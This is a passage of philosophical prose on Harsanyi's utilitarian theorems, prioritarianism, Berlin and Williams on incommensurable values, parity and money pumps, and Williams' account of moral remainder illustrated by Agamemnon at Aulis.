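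None of the premises mentions addition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where it comes from. Suppose that Ann would like an apple and Bill a strawberry. We could toss a coin to decide whether both of them get their fruit or neither does. Or we could toss it to decide which one of them gets it. Each has a 50 per cent chance either way, so by the Pareto condition the two prospects are equally good. Let V stand for moral value, and set V(neither) at 0. Then

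½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(Ann only) + ½V(Bill only)

and therefore

V(both) = V(Ann only) + V(Bill only).

When only Ann is affected, the moral ranking must match hers, so V(Ann only) is her utility multiplied by some weight. The same holds when only Bill is affected. Mill and Henry Sidgwick had argued for utilitarianism but assumed, without arguing for it, that utilities should be added. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think Harsanyi's argument may be the most important contribution to ethical theory of the last century.

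An opponent can still reject a premise. The first toss always leaves Ann and Bill equally well off, and the second never does. Someone who cares about equal outcomes may prefer the first toss, even though it is no better for either of them, and so reject the Pareto condition for risky prospects. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise about the moral ranking. If there is one apple, and it would be equally good for Ann or Bill to have it, then on Harsanyi's premises tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ann. Yet the toss seems fairer. It is also doubtful that people can compare every pair of prospects, but Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop this requirement and still obtain a result that is utilitarian in a generalised sense, with a set of rules for adding up instead of a single one.

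### What prioritarians change

Sen raised the different objection that, even if the proof is sound, we may not be entitled to assume that Harsanyi's utilities measure well-being. Suppose that a person with well-being w has a utility of √w. We still have to add the utilities, but the two societies of ten no longer have equal totals. The equal society's total is 10 × √5, or about 22.4, while the unequal society's is 9 × √1 + √41, or about 15.4.

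This is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off the recipient is. Derek Parfit gave the view its name. Prioritarians still add up people's gains and losses, but they first give more weight to those of people who are worse off. They need not think equality is good in itself, since they consider how badly off people are in absolute terms rather than relative to others.

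We need a further premise to get from the theorem to utilitarianism, namely that a prospect's value for a person is just the well-being he can expect from it. On this premise, 5 units for certain are no better for him than an even chance of 10 or nothing. The philosopher John Broome points out that the premise is implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. Given the other premises, the correct attitude to risks with one's well-being must be the same for everyone, and neutrality looks less arbitrary than any particular degree of caution.

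That is a fairly weak reason for accepting such a strong claim. Broome has also proposed that well-being may have no natural unit, so we are free to define one using gambles. This would protect utilitarianism, but it would also make its indifference between the two societies less informative, since we could not say that one person had 41 units until we knew which gambles were worth taking for his kind of life. The theorem does support a more modest conclusion, that our attitudes to risk and inequality must match. Anyone who favours the worse off for prioritarian reasons should also think it wise for people to be cautious with their own well-being.

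A prioritarian gives extra weight to the minority's losses, but this may not be enough to prevent their expulsion. Suppose everyone starts with 600 units, and expulsion leaves each member of the minority with 100 and everyone else with 601.

| What we add up | Majority's gain | Minority's loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | Expel |
| Its square root | 20,404 | 14,495 | Expel |
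| Its natural logarithm | 1,665 | 1,792 | Do not expel |

The logarithm gives more weight to the worse off than the square root does, and in this example that is enough to rule out expelling the minority. But another 100,000 prejudiced citizens would raise the majority's gain to about 1,832 and reverse the result. Prioritarians therefore have a good answer to the complaint about unequal shares, but on their view the majority's disgust still counts in favour of expulsion, and enough of it would outweigh the minority's loss.

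### Excluding antisocial preferences

Harsanyi thought such disgust should not count at all. He filtered people's preferences twice before adding them up, first replacing their actual preferences with those they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable frame of mind. Some prejudice would disappear at this stage. Harsanyi observed in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) that someone who resents a bad teacher may carry the attitude over to a stranger with similar looks or a similar accent. Someone who realised his dislike had started this way might well want to be rid of it.

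But some people still hate others when they know the facts, so Harsanyi also excluded all "clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", even when people keep them after reflection. He thought utilitarianism rests on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige me to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi wrote that the malicious man still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

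Sen and Williams asked which preferences Harsanyi's exclusion covers. Presumably it does not cover every wish that conflicts with somebody else's, or it would rule out ordinary competition. If it covers any preference directed against other people's preferences, it rules out many moral attitudes, including Harsanyi's own objection to envy. Harsanyi admitted that he had no precise test. He admired the German philosopher Leonard Nelson's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, but said that Nelson had given no clear criterion for it, and left the matter for another occasion. Williams' case would be hard for any such test, because the majority may only want to avoid seeing the minority, without wishing them any harm.

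Exclusion also makes utility harder to measure. Harsanyi measures utility by a person's choices between whole prospects, and Sen and Williams doubted that those choices would stay consistent once the malice was removed. Suppose a man turns down a good job because he would have to share an office with a member of the minority. To find out what the job is worth to him without his prejudice, we have to guess how he would choose if he were a rather different man. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, makes a related complaint about excluding rash or overexcited choices. He argues that Harsanyi made his theory internally inconsistent, and potentially hostile to individual freedom, by not applying the method strictly.

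It might be less arbitrary to ignore all preferences about how other people fare, kind or unkind. If Ann gains 5 units and Bill wants her to do well, counting his wish as well as her gain seems to count the same benefit twice. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng took a position of this sort, ignoring bare concern or malice towards other people but including any happiness or unhappiness that people feel on their account. This is a principled line for a utilitarian to draw, but it does not help the minority, because the majority feel their discomfort and it therefore still counts.

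A utilitarian can correct for mistakes of fact without appealing to any value besides utility, since the standard is what the person himself would want if he knew better. Excluding malice that survives this correction requires some further value, because it treats two equally strong satisfactions differently according to what people are satisfied about, and no difference in the amount of well-being could justify that. Harsanyi defended the exclusion by appealing to goodwill, but goodwill towards everyone extends to the malicious, and Smart started from the same benevolence and concluded that the sadist's pleasure was good. The exclusion seems to depend on a separate principle, something like the idea that people should not have to suffer because others dislike them. Sen and Williams likewise described Harsanyi's motive as "a simple moral one", which no formal condition on preferences could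 capture.

A utilitarian could adopt that principle openly, and his theory would probably be better for it. But he would then be using one principle to decide which satisfactions count and another to add them up, and he could no longer claim that only well-being matters in itself. Smart avoided this by counting every satisfaction, so the minority's safety depends on the size of the side effects.

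## Justice against loyalty, and weighing values without a common measure

Anyone who accepts more than one basic principle needs some way to decide between them when they conflict. A utilitarian may doubt that people can do this rationally without a common unit. Williams discussed the question in several places, including a short paper with Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas best known for arguing that fundamental human values conflict. The political theorist George Crowder had objected that if Berlin was right, reason cannot settle such conflicts, so Berlin's view gives no support to liberalism. In *Pluralism and Liberalism*, Berlin and Williams (1994) replied that Crowder had confused several different claims, and they discussed his example of justice and loyalty.

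Suppose Tom, the treasurer of a village sports club, tells his old friend Nell that he has taken money from the club. Justice gives her a reason to report him, and loyalty gives her a reason to keep his secret. In one version, Tom took £4,000 and the committee is about to dismiss the bookkeeper for it. Most people would think Nell has to speak up, however close she and Tom are. In another version, he took £40 two years ago when his wages were late, put it back within the month, and nobody else came under suspicion. If Nell reported him now, most people would think her a poor friend.

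### No unit, no rule and no answer

Someone could say three different things about Nell's position:

- No common unit: there is nothing, such as an amount of well-being, in which she could express both what justice demands and what loyalty demands.
- No fixed priority rule: justice does not always defeat loyalty, and loyalty does not always defeat justice.
- No rational answer: nobody can say anything reasonable about which should prevail in a particular case, so Nell has to go by her own tastes.

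Berlin and Williams accept that there is no common unit and no fixed priority rule, which is what they mean by calling values incommensurable. But they call the claim that there is no rational answer "obviously false". Nell can point to the innocent bookkeeper in one version of the story and to the repaid £40 in the other. Another friend could challenge her with something she has missed, such as that Tom is about to become treasurer of a much larger charity. Nell and the friend are giving each other reasons, and they may come to agree.

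Berlin and Williams saw no reason to think a rule that justice always comes first is more rational than a judgement about Tom in particular. People who accept the same rule will agree about the cases they think it covers, but so will people who agree about what matters in those cases. People who disagree about Nell are at least as likely to disagree about the rule.

A defender of rules could add a threshold. Chang's (2013) survey, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, describes views on which one value takes absolute priority over another only above a certain amount. Justice might take priority over loyalty whenever more than £500 is missing. But then Nell would have to report Tom for taking £501 even if he had long since repaid it, and could keep quiet about £499 even if the bookkeeper was losing her job over it. Each exception we add for such cases brings the rule closer to the judgement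 it was meant to replace.

Lawyers face a professional version of Nell's problem, because they owe loyalty to their clients and also serve the courts. Wendel, in *Value Pluralism in Legal Ethics*, describes how American courts and commentators have tried to settle the conflict with a priority rule. In 1993 a federal appeals court said that a lawyer's duties of confidence and vigorous advocacy are "trumped ultimately" by the duty to guard against deceit. Wendel points out that the case involved no real conflict, since the lawyer had invented a duty of loyalty to avoid punishment for an obvious fraud. He thinks the values lawyers serve are often incommensurable, but lawyers can still reason about hard cases by drawing on the traditions of their profession.

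Berlin and Williams thought that simple, published rules are the better way to settle some conflicts, particularly in public policy. A sports club might sensibly require its officers to report any missing money, so that nobody has to weigh the loss against a friendship. But they held that no mechanical procedure could decide which conflicts to leave to rules, so nobody could turn practical reasoning entirely into an algorithm. A utilitarian will disagree, because his theory offers a test, which is whether adopting the rule produces the most well-being. Berlin and Williams therefore assume here that there is no common currency, so this part of their argument cannot help to prove it.

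One could also deny that Nell faces a conflict. Perhaps true friends never help to hide an injustice, so loyalty, properly understood, never requires her to act unjustly. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took this approach to liberty and equality. Queloz (2023) explains in *The Dworkin–Williams debate* that Dworkin defined liberty as the part of people's freedom that a government would be wrong to restrict. On that definition, a fair tax takes away some of a rich man's freedom but none of his liberty. Dworkin said that pluralists need to argue that the conceptions of liberty and equality that conflict are the right ones to use.

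That is a reasonable demand. Williams' answer was partly political. The losers from a decision still need a way to say what they have lost, and the winners need to acknowledge that loss if they want the losers to accept the result. Something similar is true of friends. If Nell reports Tom and then tells him that real loyalty required it, she treats his complaint as a misunderstanding of the word "loyalty".

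### How much Williams denied

Williams defended Berlin's pluralism in his 1979 paper *Conflicts of values*. He credited Berlin with insisting that there are many values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one another, and that we therefore cannot conceive of eliminating every conflict without some loss of value. In a passage that Queloz quotes, Williams says that one person with "a more generous range of human values" could find the conflict between liberty and equality within himself. He did not think that such conflicts arise mainly between groups with different ideals.

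These claims leave open how far an appeal to values can settle a conflict. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports Henry Richardson's distinction between strong and weak commensurability. Strong commensurability means that the same value ranks the options in every conflict. If only weak commensurability holds, some value ranks the options in each conflict, but it may differ from one conflict to the next and may be one of the values in dispute. For instance, Nell might settle her problem by asking what justice requires, and settle another by asking what would be kindest.

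A pluralist could therefore make any of the following claims, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. No single value settles every conflict.
2. Some conflicts are such that no value settles them.
3. Reason never settles a conflict of values.

Williams clearly accepted that no single value settles every conflict, and he seems also to have thought that some conflicts have no resolution. According to the London Review of Books' *Moral Luck*, a review of the collection that reprints his paper, he argued that we should expect some irresoluble conflicts of principle, and that some of these are tragic. But he denied that reason is always powerless. Utilitarians need one value to settle every conflict, so his critique requires only the weakest claim on the list, that no single value does. Showing that people often resolve conflicts sensibly is therefore not enough to refute him.

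### Beauty and cost

Williams argues most directly against a common currency in the first chapter of *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, where he asks why philosophers try to reduce ethical considerations to one or two basic kinds, such as duties or good outcomes. He thought one reason is that they assume nobody can rationally weigh two considerations against each other without a common consideration by which to compare them. He called this assumption "at once very powerful and utterly baseless".

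His evidence was ordinary experience. A couple choosing a house can weigh the view against the price without treating the view as a kind of saving, or both as amounts of some third thing. Politicians know that the considerations they balance are not all of the same kind. People compare jobs, holidays and companions without a set of weights, and regularly reach conclusions they regard as rational, or at least reasonable.

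This proves less than Williams suggests. A traveller can tell which of two suitcases is heavier by lifting them, even if she has no scales and has never heard of a kilogram, but their weights determine whether she is right. A utilitarian can say that the couple likewise compare the houses by feel, but that the better house is the one that will give people more well-being. In utilitarian terms, well-being is then a criterion and not a decision procedure. The examples refute the view that people must consult a common unit to compare things rationally, but not the view that a common quantity makes the comparisons correct.

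Williams also placed the burden of proof on theorists who reduce all ethical considerations to one. We have independent evidence that suitcases have weight, since different scales give the same reading, and he asked what comparable reason there is to accept the reduction. If theorists mean to describe how people think, he said, they are wrong, because we use many different considerations, as we might expect of people who inherited a long and complicated tradition. If they are looking for a deeper truth about ethics, it is unclear why that truth should be simple, and perhaps we need as many concepts as we find we need.

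Monism is the belief that there is only one ultimate value, and pluralism is the belief that there are several, none of which reduces to another. In Chang's example, beauty reduces to pleasure if a painting's beauty is nothing more than the pleasure it gives to people who look at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* credits monism with relative simplicity, but also reports an argument that even utilitarians who care only about pleasure should be pluralists, because they also need to explain why pain is bad, and an account of why pleasure is good may not explain that.

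The choice between monism and pluralism affects how a person should think. In *Value incommensurability*, Richardson observes that if all values had the right sort of common measure, we would not need to spend much time refining our idea of each one and could concentrate on how much each option adds to the total. A monist in Nell's place would therefore estimate the effects of speaking and of keeping quiet. A pluralist would also have to think about what friendship is, and whether Tom was asking for her loyalty or taking advantage of it.

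### Why people believe in a common currency

Because people's own experience contradicts this widespread assumption, Williams did not think a mere intellectual error could explain it. He traced it to modern public life, where officials are supposed to base every decision on grounds they can spell out. People have come to apply this standard to their private decisions and to practical reason itself. They then get the causation backwards, taking the public standard to be an application of some independent ideal of rationality. He added that public bodies do not meet the standard, and that it probably does little to make them answerable.

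This social history is suggestive, but it is not an argument against the belief, since people sometimes acquire true beliefs for poor reasons. It also doesn't explain why public reasons would have to be figures. A planning inspector can explain his decision without a common unit by writing that the church is the finest in the county and that moving the runway would cost little. People who demand public reasons will demand figures only if they also want something else, such as a way for outsiders to check that the inspector has treated two villages alike. That is a reasonable thing to want, even if figures often fail to provide it.

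### Incommensurable but comparable

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics. The Pythagoreans discovered that no unit, however small, fits exactly into both the side of a square and its diagonal, because the ratio of the two lengths, √2, is not a ratio of whole numbers. According to a legend that Chang repeats, either the gods or his fellow Pythagoreans drowned Hippasus of Metapontum for making this public. Yet the diagonal is plainly longer than the side, and mathematicians now place both lengths on the single scale of real numbers.

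Values can be incommensurable even when people can compare the options that involve them. We have no precise scale for artistic merit, but we can still rank a great poet above a bad novelist. Two options are incomparable only if neither is better and they are not equally good. Parfit (1991), in *Isaiah Berlin*, accused the philosopher John Gray of confusing incommensurability with incomparability in his reading of Berlin.

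In her *Introduction* to a collection she edited in 1997, Chang adds that every comparison must be made in some respect, which she calls a covering value. Cheese is clearly a better housewarming present than chalk, even though the two are a standard example of things that people cannot compare. She thinks there is good reason to believe that people can justify a choice only if they can compare the options in the respect that matters to the choice.

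Chang's requirement is compatible with Williams' position. A covering value may look like the common consideration that Williams said we do not need, but it can include very different things. A committee appointing a philosopher compares the candidates' philosophical talent, which includes originality, insight and clarity of thought, and its members need not treat these as amounts of one thing. In the same way, Nell can ask which course would be best, all things considered, without supposing that justice and loyalty are amounts of the same thing. But Chang's requirement also leads to the best reply to Williams.

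### One scale without one good

If people can compare the options in each case, a utilitarian may say, then in principle they can rank all the options, and a ranking is enough to produce a scale. The ranking has to meet two conditions, both of which Harsanyi also assumed:

- Completeness: of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

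When the number of options is finite, we can give each one a score equal to the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. Suppose A is better than B. By transitivity, A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as. A's score also counts A itself, which B's score does not, so A's score is higher. If A and B are equally good, they are at least as good as the same options, so their scores are equal. The scores therefore match the ranking.

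Suppose that Tom has taken the £4,000 and Nell ranks four things that she could do, with the best first.

| What Nell does | Justice to the bookkeeper | Loyalty to Tom | Score | Score squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades Tom to confess, and goes with him | High | High | 4 | 16 |
| Warns Tom, then reports him | High | Medium | 3 | 9 |
| Reports him behind his back | High | Low | 2 | 4 |
| Keeps his secret | Low | High | 1 | 1 |

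The top three are easy to rank because they are equally just and differ only in loyalty. Nell has to weigh justice against loyalty when she ranks reporting Tom behind his back above keeping his secret. If he had taken £40 and repaid it, she might rank keeping his secret first. The method can handle this because it scores whole, fully described options, not justice and loyalty separately.

The squared scores represent her ranking just as well as the original ones, and so would any other numbers in the same order. Helping Tom to confess is therefore not twice as good as reporting him behind his back just because it scores 4 rather than 2, and the gaps between the scores mean nothing either. More importantly, Nell had to compare justice with loyalty before anyone could work out the scores, so the scores cannot be what she was comparing.

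With infinitely many options, a ranking must meet a further condition before real numbers can represent it. Suppose that justice and loyalty could each take any value from 0 to 1, and that Nell always put justice first and used loyalty only to break ties. Her ranking would be complete and transitive, but no assignment of real numbers could represent it. At each level of justice, the option with full loyalty would need a higher score than the option with none, and the gap between the two scores would contain at least one fraction. The gaps for different levels of justice would not overlap, so each level would need its own fraction. This is impossible, because there are more levels of justice between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

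Economists usually exclude rankings like this by assuming continuity, which means roughly that a small enough change in the options never reverses a clear preference. So the strict priority rule is harder to put on a single scale than many rankings that trade one value off against another, even though it looks like the tidiest way to resolve conflicts.

The argument shows that a single scale does not require a single good, so Williams' opponents can accept that justice and loyalty are entirely different things and still rank every option on one scale. But to add up people's gains and losses, a utilitarian needs more than a ranking. He needs numbers whose differences mean something, like degrees of temperature. Harsanyi's gambles can supply such numbers, but only with further assumptions. Chang points out that Bentham's and Mill's theories need a common unit, while a consequentialist who simply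 tells people to bring about the best available outcome may only need to compare outcomes.

### Small improvements

The reply depends on completeness, and there is a good argument against completeness. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject gives Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Suppose that neither career seems better to this person, Clara. If the two were equally good, any improvement in one would make it better than the other. But if the lawyer's salary rose by £1,000 a year, Clara would think law better than it was before, yet still not better than music.

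If law and music were equally good, they would have the same score. Law with the extra £1,000 has a higher score than law alone, so it would also have a higher score than music, and would be better. Clara denies that law with the extra £1,000 is better than music. If she is right, law and music are not equally good, and since neither is better than the other, they are incomparable. No single set of scores can then represent the value of her options.

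Some philosophers reply that Clara just doesn't know enough. If she could see both lives in full, she might find that one was slightly better. This explanation is plausible for careers, since nobody can know at eighteen how they will turn out. It is less plausible for things we already know well. A reader who knows a sonnet and a short story by heart may still be unable to rank them, and may doubt that another reading would help.

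Others appeal to the logic of comparison. In 2023 Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl defended the view that our concepts or language rule out incomparability. One possible argument is that every comparative, such as "better" or "taller", ranks any two things, so one must be at least as good, or at least as tall, as the other. If they are right, Clara has made a mistake somewhere, but she cannot learn from the argument whether law is better, music is better, or the two are equal.

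### Vagueness, imprecision and parity

John Broome thinks cases like Clara's are vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle whether they are bald. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that law is better than music.

Broome's argument is roughly this. He imagines raising the lawyer's salary by £1,000 at a time, from a level at which music is clearly better to one at which law is clearly better. Suppose that for some range in the middle it is simply false that either is better. It would be odd if that range ended at a precise salary, so just above it there should be some salaries at which it is indeterminate whether law is better, though still false that music is. Broome then appeals to what he calls the collapsing principle, which implies that if it is false that music is better than law, but not false that law is better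 than music, then law is better. Law is therefore better at those salaries, which contradicts the assumption that this was indeterminate. Broome concludes that every case in the middle range is vague.

Several philosophers have published counterexamples to the collapsing principle. If Broome is right, however, the idea of a single ranking survives in a weakened form. Each way of making "better" precise would give a complete ranking, though none would be uniquely correct.

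Parfit thought the values themselves were imprecise. He imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. The second poet is slightly better than the first, and neither the first poet nor the novelist is worse than the other, but it does not follow that the second poet is better than the novelist. As a rough illustration, the first poet and the novelist might have 100 points each, and a poet might be better than a novelist only if he leads by more than 10. A second poet with 101 points is then better than the first, because we can compare poets with each other quite precisely, but he is not better than the novelist. A third poet with 115 points is better than all of them. Parfit insisted that the imprecision does not come from ignorance or vague concepts, and that it is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

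Chang proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls parity. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. We can compare Mozart with the last sculptor. Chang thinks that a small difference in a single respect cannot make two things incomparable if they were comparable before, so we can work back along the series, one sculptor at a time, and conclude that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo. Since neither is more creative, and they are too different to be exactly equal, she says that they are on a par. (She reserves "incomparable" for things that stand in no positive relation at all.)

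A weakness of this argument is that it resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. If removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, it seems we could remove every grain and still have a heap. A series of small steps may be harmful even if each step looks harmless.

Wlodek Rabinowicz has offered a less mysterious account of parity. Two options are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. An option is better only when everyone is rationally required to prefer it. On this view, Clara can reasonably prefer either career, but she cannot reasonably prefer law without the extra £1,000 to law with it. We can then represent the value of her options by a set of permissible rankings instead of a single one. Some put law above music and others put music above law, but all put the better-paid legal career above the worse-paid one.

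### Money pumps

Defenders of completeness can still argue that someone with gaps in her ranking is open to exploitation. Suppose that Clara has an offer to work as a lawyer for £51,000 a year, and that a dealer in jobs proposes a series of swaps:

1. He offers her a place in an orchestra in exchange. Neither job is better, so nothing in her ranking forbids the swap, and she accepts.
2. He then offers her a job as a lawyer for £50,000 in exchange for the orchestra place. Again neither job is better, and she accepts.

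Clara now has the career she started with, but at £1,000 a year less. The dealer can repeat the trick with salaries of £49,000 and £48,000, as long as she cannot rank the jobs against the orchestra. Philosophers call this a money pump. It would not work on someone who ranked all the options and acted on that ranking. If Clara thought the orchestra at least as good as law at £51,000, then by transitivity she would think it better than law at £50,000, and would refuse the second swap.

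The main reply is that Clara's ranking permits each swap but does not require it. She can protect herself by never accepting a job worse than one she has already given up. She may swap law at £51,000 for the orchestra, but she will then turn down law at £50,000. The dealer gets nothing from her, and she still does not have to say either career is better.

This policy makes her choice depend on the past. Another musician with the same values who was never offered £51,000 could accept law at £50,000, while Clara must refuse it. A defender of completeness may think this irrational, because the earlier offer is gone and both women now face the same options. He may add that Clara now acts as if the orchestra were at least as good as the better-paid job, so in practice she has filled the gap in her ranking.

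But she filled it by choosing. If she had kept the first job, she would have filled it the opposite way, and neither choice need have been a mistake. The policy also seems sensible, since people often stick with a career partly because of what they gave up for it. The money pump gives Clara a good reason to plan ahead and remember what she has done, but it does not show that one career was at least as good as the other before she chose.

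### One ranking and one kind of value

Even a successful money pump argument would give monism little support. It would show that rational people rank all their options, but that ranking could come from several values that have nothing in common. Monism does not guarantee a complete ranking either. The philosopher Michael Stocker has pointed out that a single value such as pleasure can have different aspects, like the rush of hearing good news and the lazy pleasure of an afternoon on the beach. Someone who cared only about pleasure might find it as hard to choose between these as Clara finds it to choose between law and music.

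Williams' argument is therefore strong against utilitarians who infer from people's ability to weigh values rationally that all values must be forms of well-being. People could weigh values just as rationally if they were different in kind. A utilitarian can still believe that only well-being matters in itself, but he has to defend that belief directly, by showing that apparent counterexamples such as loyalty matter only because of the well-being they bring.

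The argument is much weaker against a theory that ranks outcomes without claiming that they share a common substance. Small improvements pose some difficulty for such a theory, but its defenders can treat the gaps as vague, or use a set of rankings and leave people free to choose when these disagree. A consequentialist of this kind could include justice and loyalty among the things that make an outcome good and agree with Nell about every version of Tom's story. He could rightly call his view a single ranking of outcomes, but it would no longer be utilitarianism, and he would have accepted most of what Williams and Berlin said about values. He would also have to decide whether Nell still has something to regret after rightly reporting her friend.

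## Agamemnon at Aulis, and what is lost when the better choice is made

If Nell reports Tom to save the bookkeeper, she may be sure she did the right thing and still feel bad about what she did to her friend. Williams argued in "Ethical Consistency" (1965, reprinted in *Problems of the Self*) that such feelings can be reasonable, and that many moral theories leave no room for them.

Williams' most extreme example comes from Aeschylus' play *Agamemnon*. The Greek fleet has gathered at Aulis to sail against Troy, but the goddess Artemis has sent winds that keep it in port. A prophet announces that she will relent only if the commander, Agamemnon, sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. If he refuses, he has to abandon the expedition and fail the men who followed him. He kills her, and the fleet sails.

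Williams imagines rational men reminding Agamemnon of his responsibilities as a commander, the many people involved and the considerations of honour. If Agamemnon accepts all this and believes he did the better thing, Williams thinks only "a glib moralist" would call him irrational for lying awake at night. He lies awake "not because of a doubt, but because of a certainty".

Sophie-Grace Chappell (2023), in *Agamemnon at Aulis*, thinks Williams made an unfortunate choice of text. She reads the scene as a step in the corruption of a character, shown from Agamemnon's own point of view. Aeschylus may not have meant him to be a decent man in a dilemma, and if Chappell is right, he is a poor model of admirable regret. But the argument does not depend on him, because it works just as well for Nell.

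### Beliefs, desires and obligations

Williams compares three kinds of conflict, one of which is between beliefs. Suppose a man believes that a certain politician became a minister in October 1964 and that the politician is a Conservative. He then learns that no Conservative took office that month. The discovery itself weakens at least one of his beliefs, and once he decides which is false, he no longer holds it. He may be sorry to give it up, as a father is sorry to give up the belief that his son survived a shipwreck. But the father is sorry because he wanted the belief to be true, not merely because he had held it.

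Desires are different. An Australian may want to spend Christmas in the Austrian snow and also in the heat at home. Finding out that he cannot do both weakens neither desire. If he goes to Austria, he may miss the heat simply because he wanted it.

Williams thought obligations resemble desires in both respects. When Nell realises that she cannot be both loyal to Tom and fair to the bookkeeper, neither claim starts to look false. After she reports Tom, she may regret it or try to make it up to him, without thinking that she chose wrongly.

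In another respect, obligations differ from desires. Someone who is tired of frustration can try to want less without denying that his old desires really conflicted. Nell cannot escape in the same way, because if she admits that friends have a real claim on her, she cannot also think she is free to ignore it. Williams concluded that moral conflicts are "neither systematically avoidable, nor all soluble without remainder". The moral remainder is the claim that still has force, and still warrants regret, after someone has rightly overridden it.

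His main targets in 1965 were two Oxford philosophers, W. D. Ross and R. M. Hare, rather than utilitarians. Ross held that at most one of two conflicting duties is the agent's actual duty, though he tried to allow that the other could leave something owing. Williams could not see how something that had failed to be the agent's duty could still have any influence. Hare held that a person in a conflict has to revise her principles. Nell might avoid the same conflict next time by replacing "never betray a friend" with "never betray a friend unless an innocent person will suffer". But then she could regret only having started with too simple a principle. Williams pointed out that she might instead learn to stay out of such situations, because both obligations would apply again.

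One could accept that Nell feels regret and still deny that it has anything to do with obligation. Perhaps she is upset only because Tom is miserable, as she would be if anyone were. Williams answered with the example of a man who breaks a promise while acting for the best, and regrets it. Hardly anyone is horrified by broken promises unless they think promises ought to be kept, so the man's regret must involve a moral thought.

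That is a good answer, but it doesn't show that the thought is true. A man brought up never to work on Sundays may feel guilty about pulling a sheep out of a ditch on a Sunday. Williams relied on our view of what decent people are like. We trust a man's promises more if he minds breaking them, even for a good reason. Williams considered the objection that such regret is irrational but admirable, and replied only that this "may well be correct".

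### Two obligations and one action

The logical case against Williams is that two conflicting obligations seem to produce a contradiction. He sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Agamemnon ought to lead the expedition.
2. Agamemnon ought to spare his daughter.
3. He cannot do both.
4. From 1 and 2, he ought to do both.
5. From 3, it is not the case that he ought to do both, because nobody is obliged to do the impossible.

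Williams avoided the contradiction between 4 and 5 by rejecting the step to 4, which let him keep both 1 and 2. That step relies on what he called the agglomeration principle, that if I ought to do one thing and ought to do another, I ought to do both. Similar principles fail elsewhere. For example, Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both. Williams admitted that he could not decisively disprove the principle for "ought". He proposed giving it up because doing so yields a more realistic picture of moral thought, so his argument will not persuade anyone who finds that picture unrealistic.

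Williams agreed that once Agamemnon has killed Iphigenia, it is no longer true that he ought to spare her, because he no longer can. But he noted that the same reasoning would apply to someone who neglected an obligation just because he felt like doing something else. It does not follow that either man had no obligation in the first place.

Agamemnon still needs one answer to what he ought to do, which Williams thought was a different question from which obligations he has. A friend could intelligibly advise him to do neither thing and "give morality a rest", though the advice would be bad. For a direct utilitarian, only one "ought" applies whenever one act would produce more well-being than the other. A utilitarian who wants to make room for regret has to find something in the outcomes to regret.

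### The larger banknote

Suppose, generously, that sailing is worth 900 units of well-being to everyone else and that Iphigenia loses 600 by dying. Sailing then raises the total by 300. If only the total matters, it is hard to see what Agamemnon has to regret. A man who swaps a £10 note for a £20 note does not regret losing the ten, because he wanted it only for what it would buy, and the twenty will buy all of that and more.

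Michael Stocker argued that people can regret an option they rightly rejected only if there is more than one value. Johnson summarised the reasoning in BEARS, an online review service. If the lesser good is of the same kind as the greater, it has nothing that the greater good lacks, so there is nothing to regret. A person who gives up knowledge for more pleasure has lost some knowledge, but a person who gives up pleasure for more pleasure seems to have lost nothing.

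Williams complained, while discussing self-blame, that the proverb about spilt milk treats every loss as replaceable. According to his essay in the book he wrote with Smart, utilitarians regard self-blame as unproductive. Iphigenia cannot be replaced as milk can, and a utilitarian has to explain why that should matter if sacrificing her increased total utility.

### Regretting another instance of the same good

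The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks Stocker's argument fails. Replying to critics of his article on the subject, Hurka (1996) holds that regret is appropriate even when the lost good is of the same kind as the one chosen, as long as it is a different instance of that kind.

Hooker (1996) explains the point with two choices. In one, you can give a friend pleasure X, or X and Y together. If you give both, you cannot sensibly regret not having given X, because you did give it. In the other, you can give 5 units of pleasure to Ann or 10 to Bill. If you choose Bill, you can regret that Ann went without, because his 10 units do not include her 5. The banknote resembles the first choice and Iphigenia's death resembles the second. This seems right, since a father who loses one of two daughters can mourn her without believing that they had different kinds of value.

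Stocker (1996) replied that Hurka had brought in several values without admitting it. If only the amount of pleasure matters, it should make no difference whether Ann or Bill has it, just as it makes no difference whether one sees a film on 68th Street or 83rd if one enjoys it equally. Stocker thinks that anyone who regrets Ann's loss for her sake already treats each person as a separate locus of value, and is therefore a pluralist. But Hurka calls a theory monistic if it gives a single explanation of why all good things are good, and this theory does, because the explanation is always pleasure.

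Much of this is a dispute about the word "pluralism", and a utilitarian can accept Stocker's use of it. But he needs a form of the theory in which he has a reason to care about Ann separately and should still choose the larger total.

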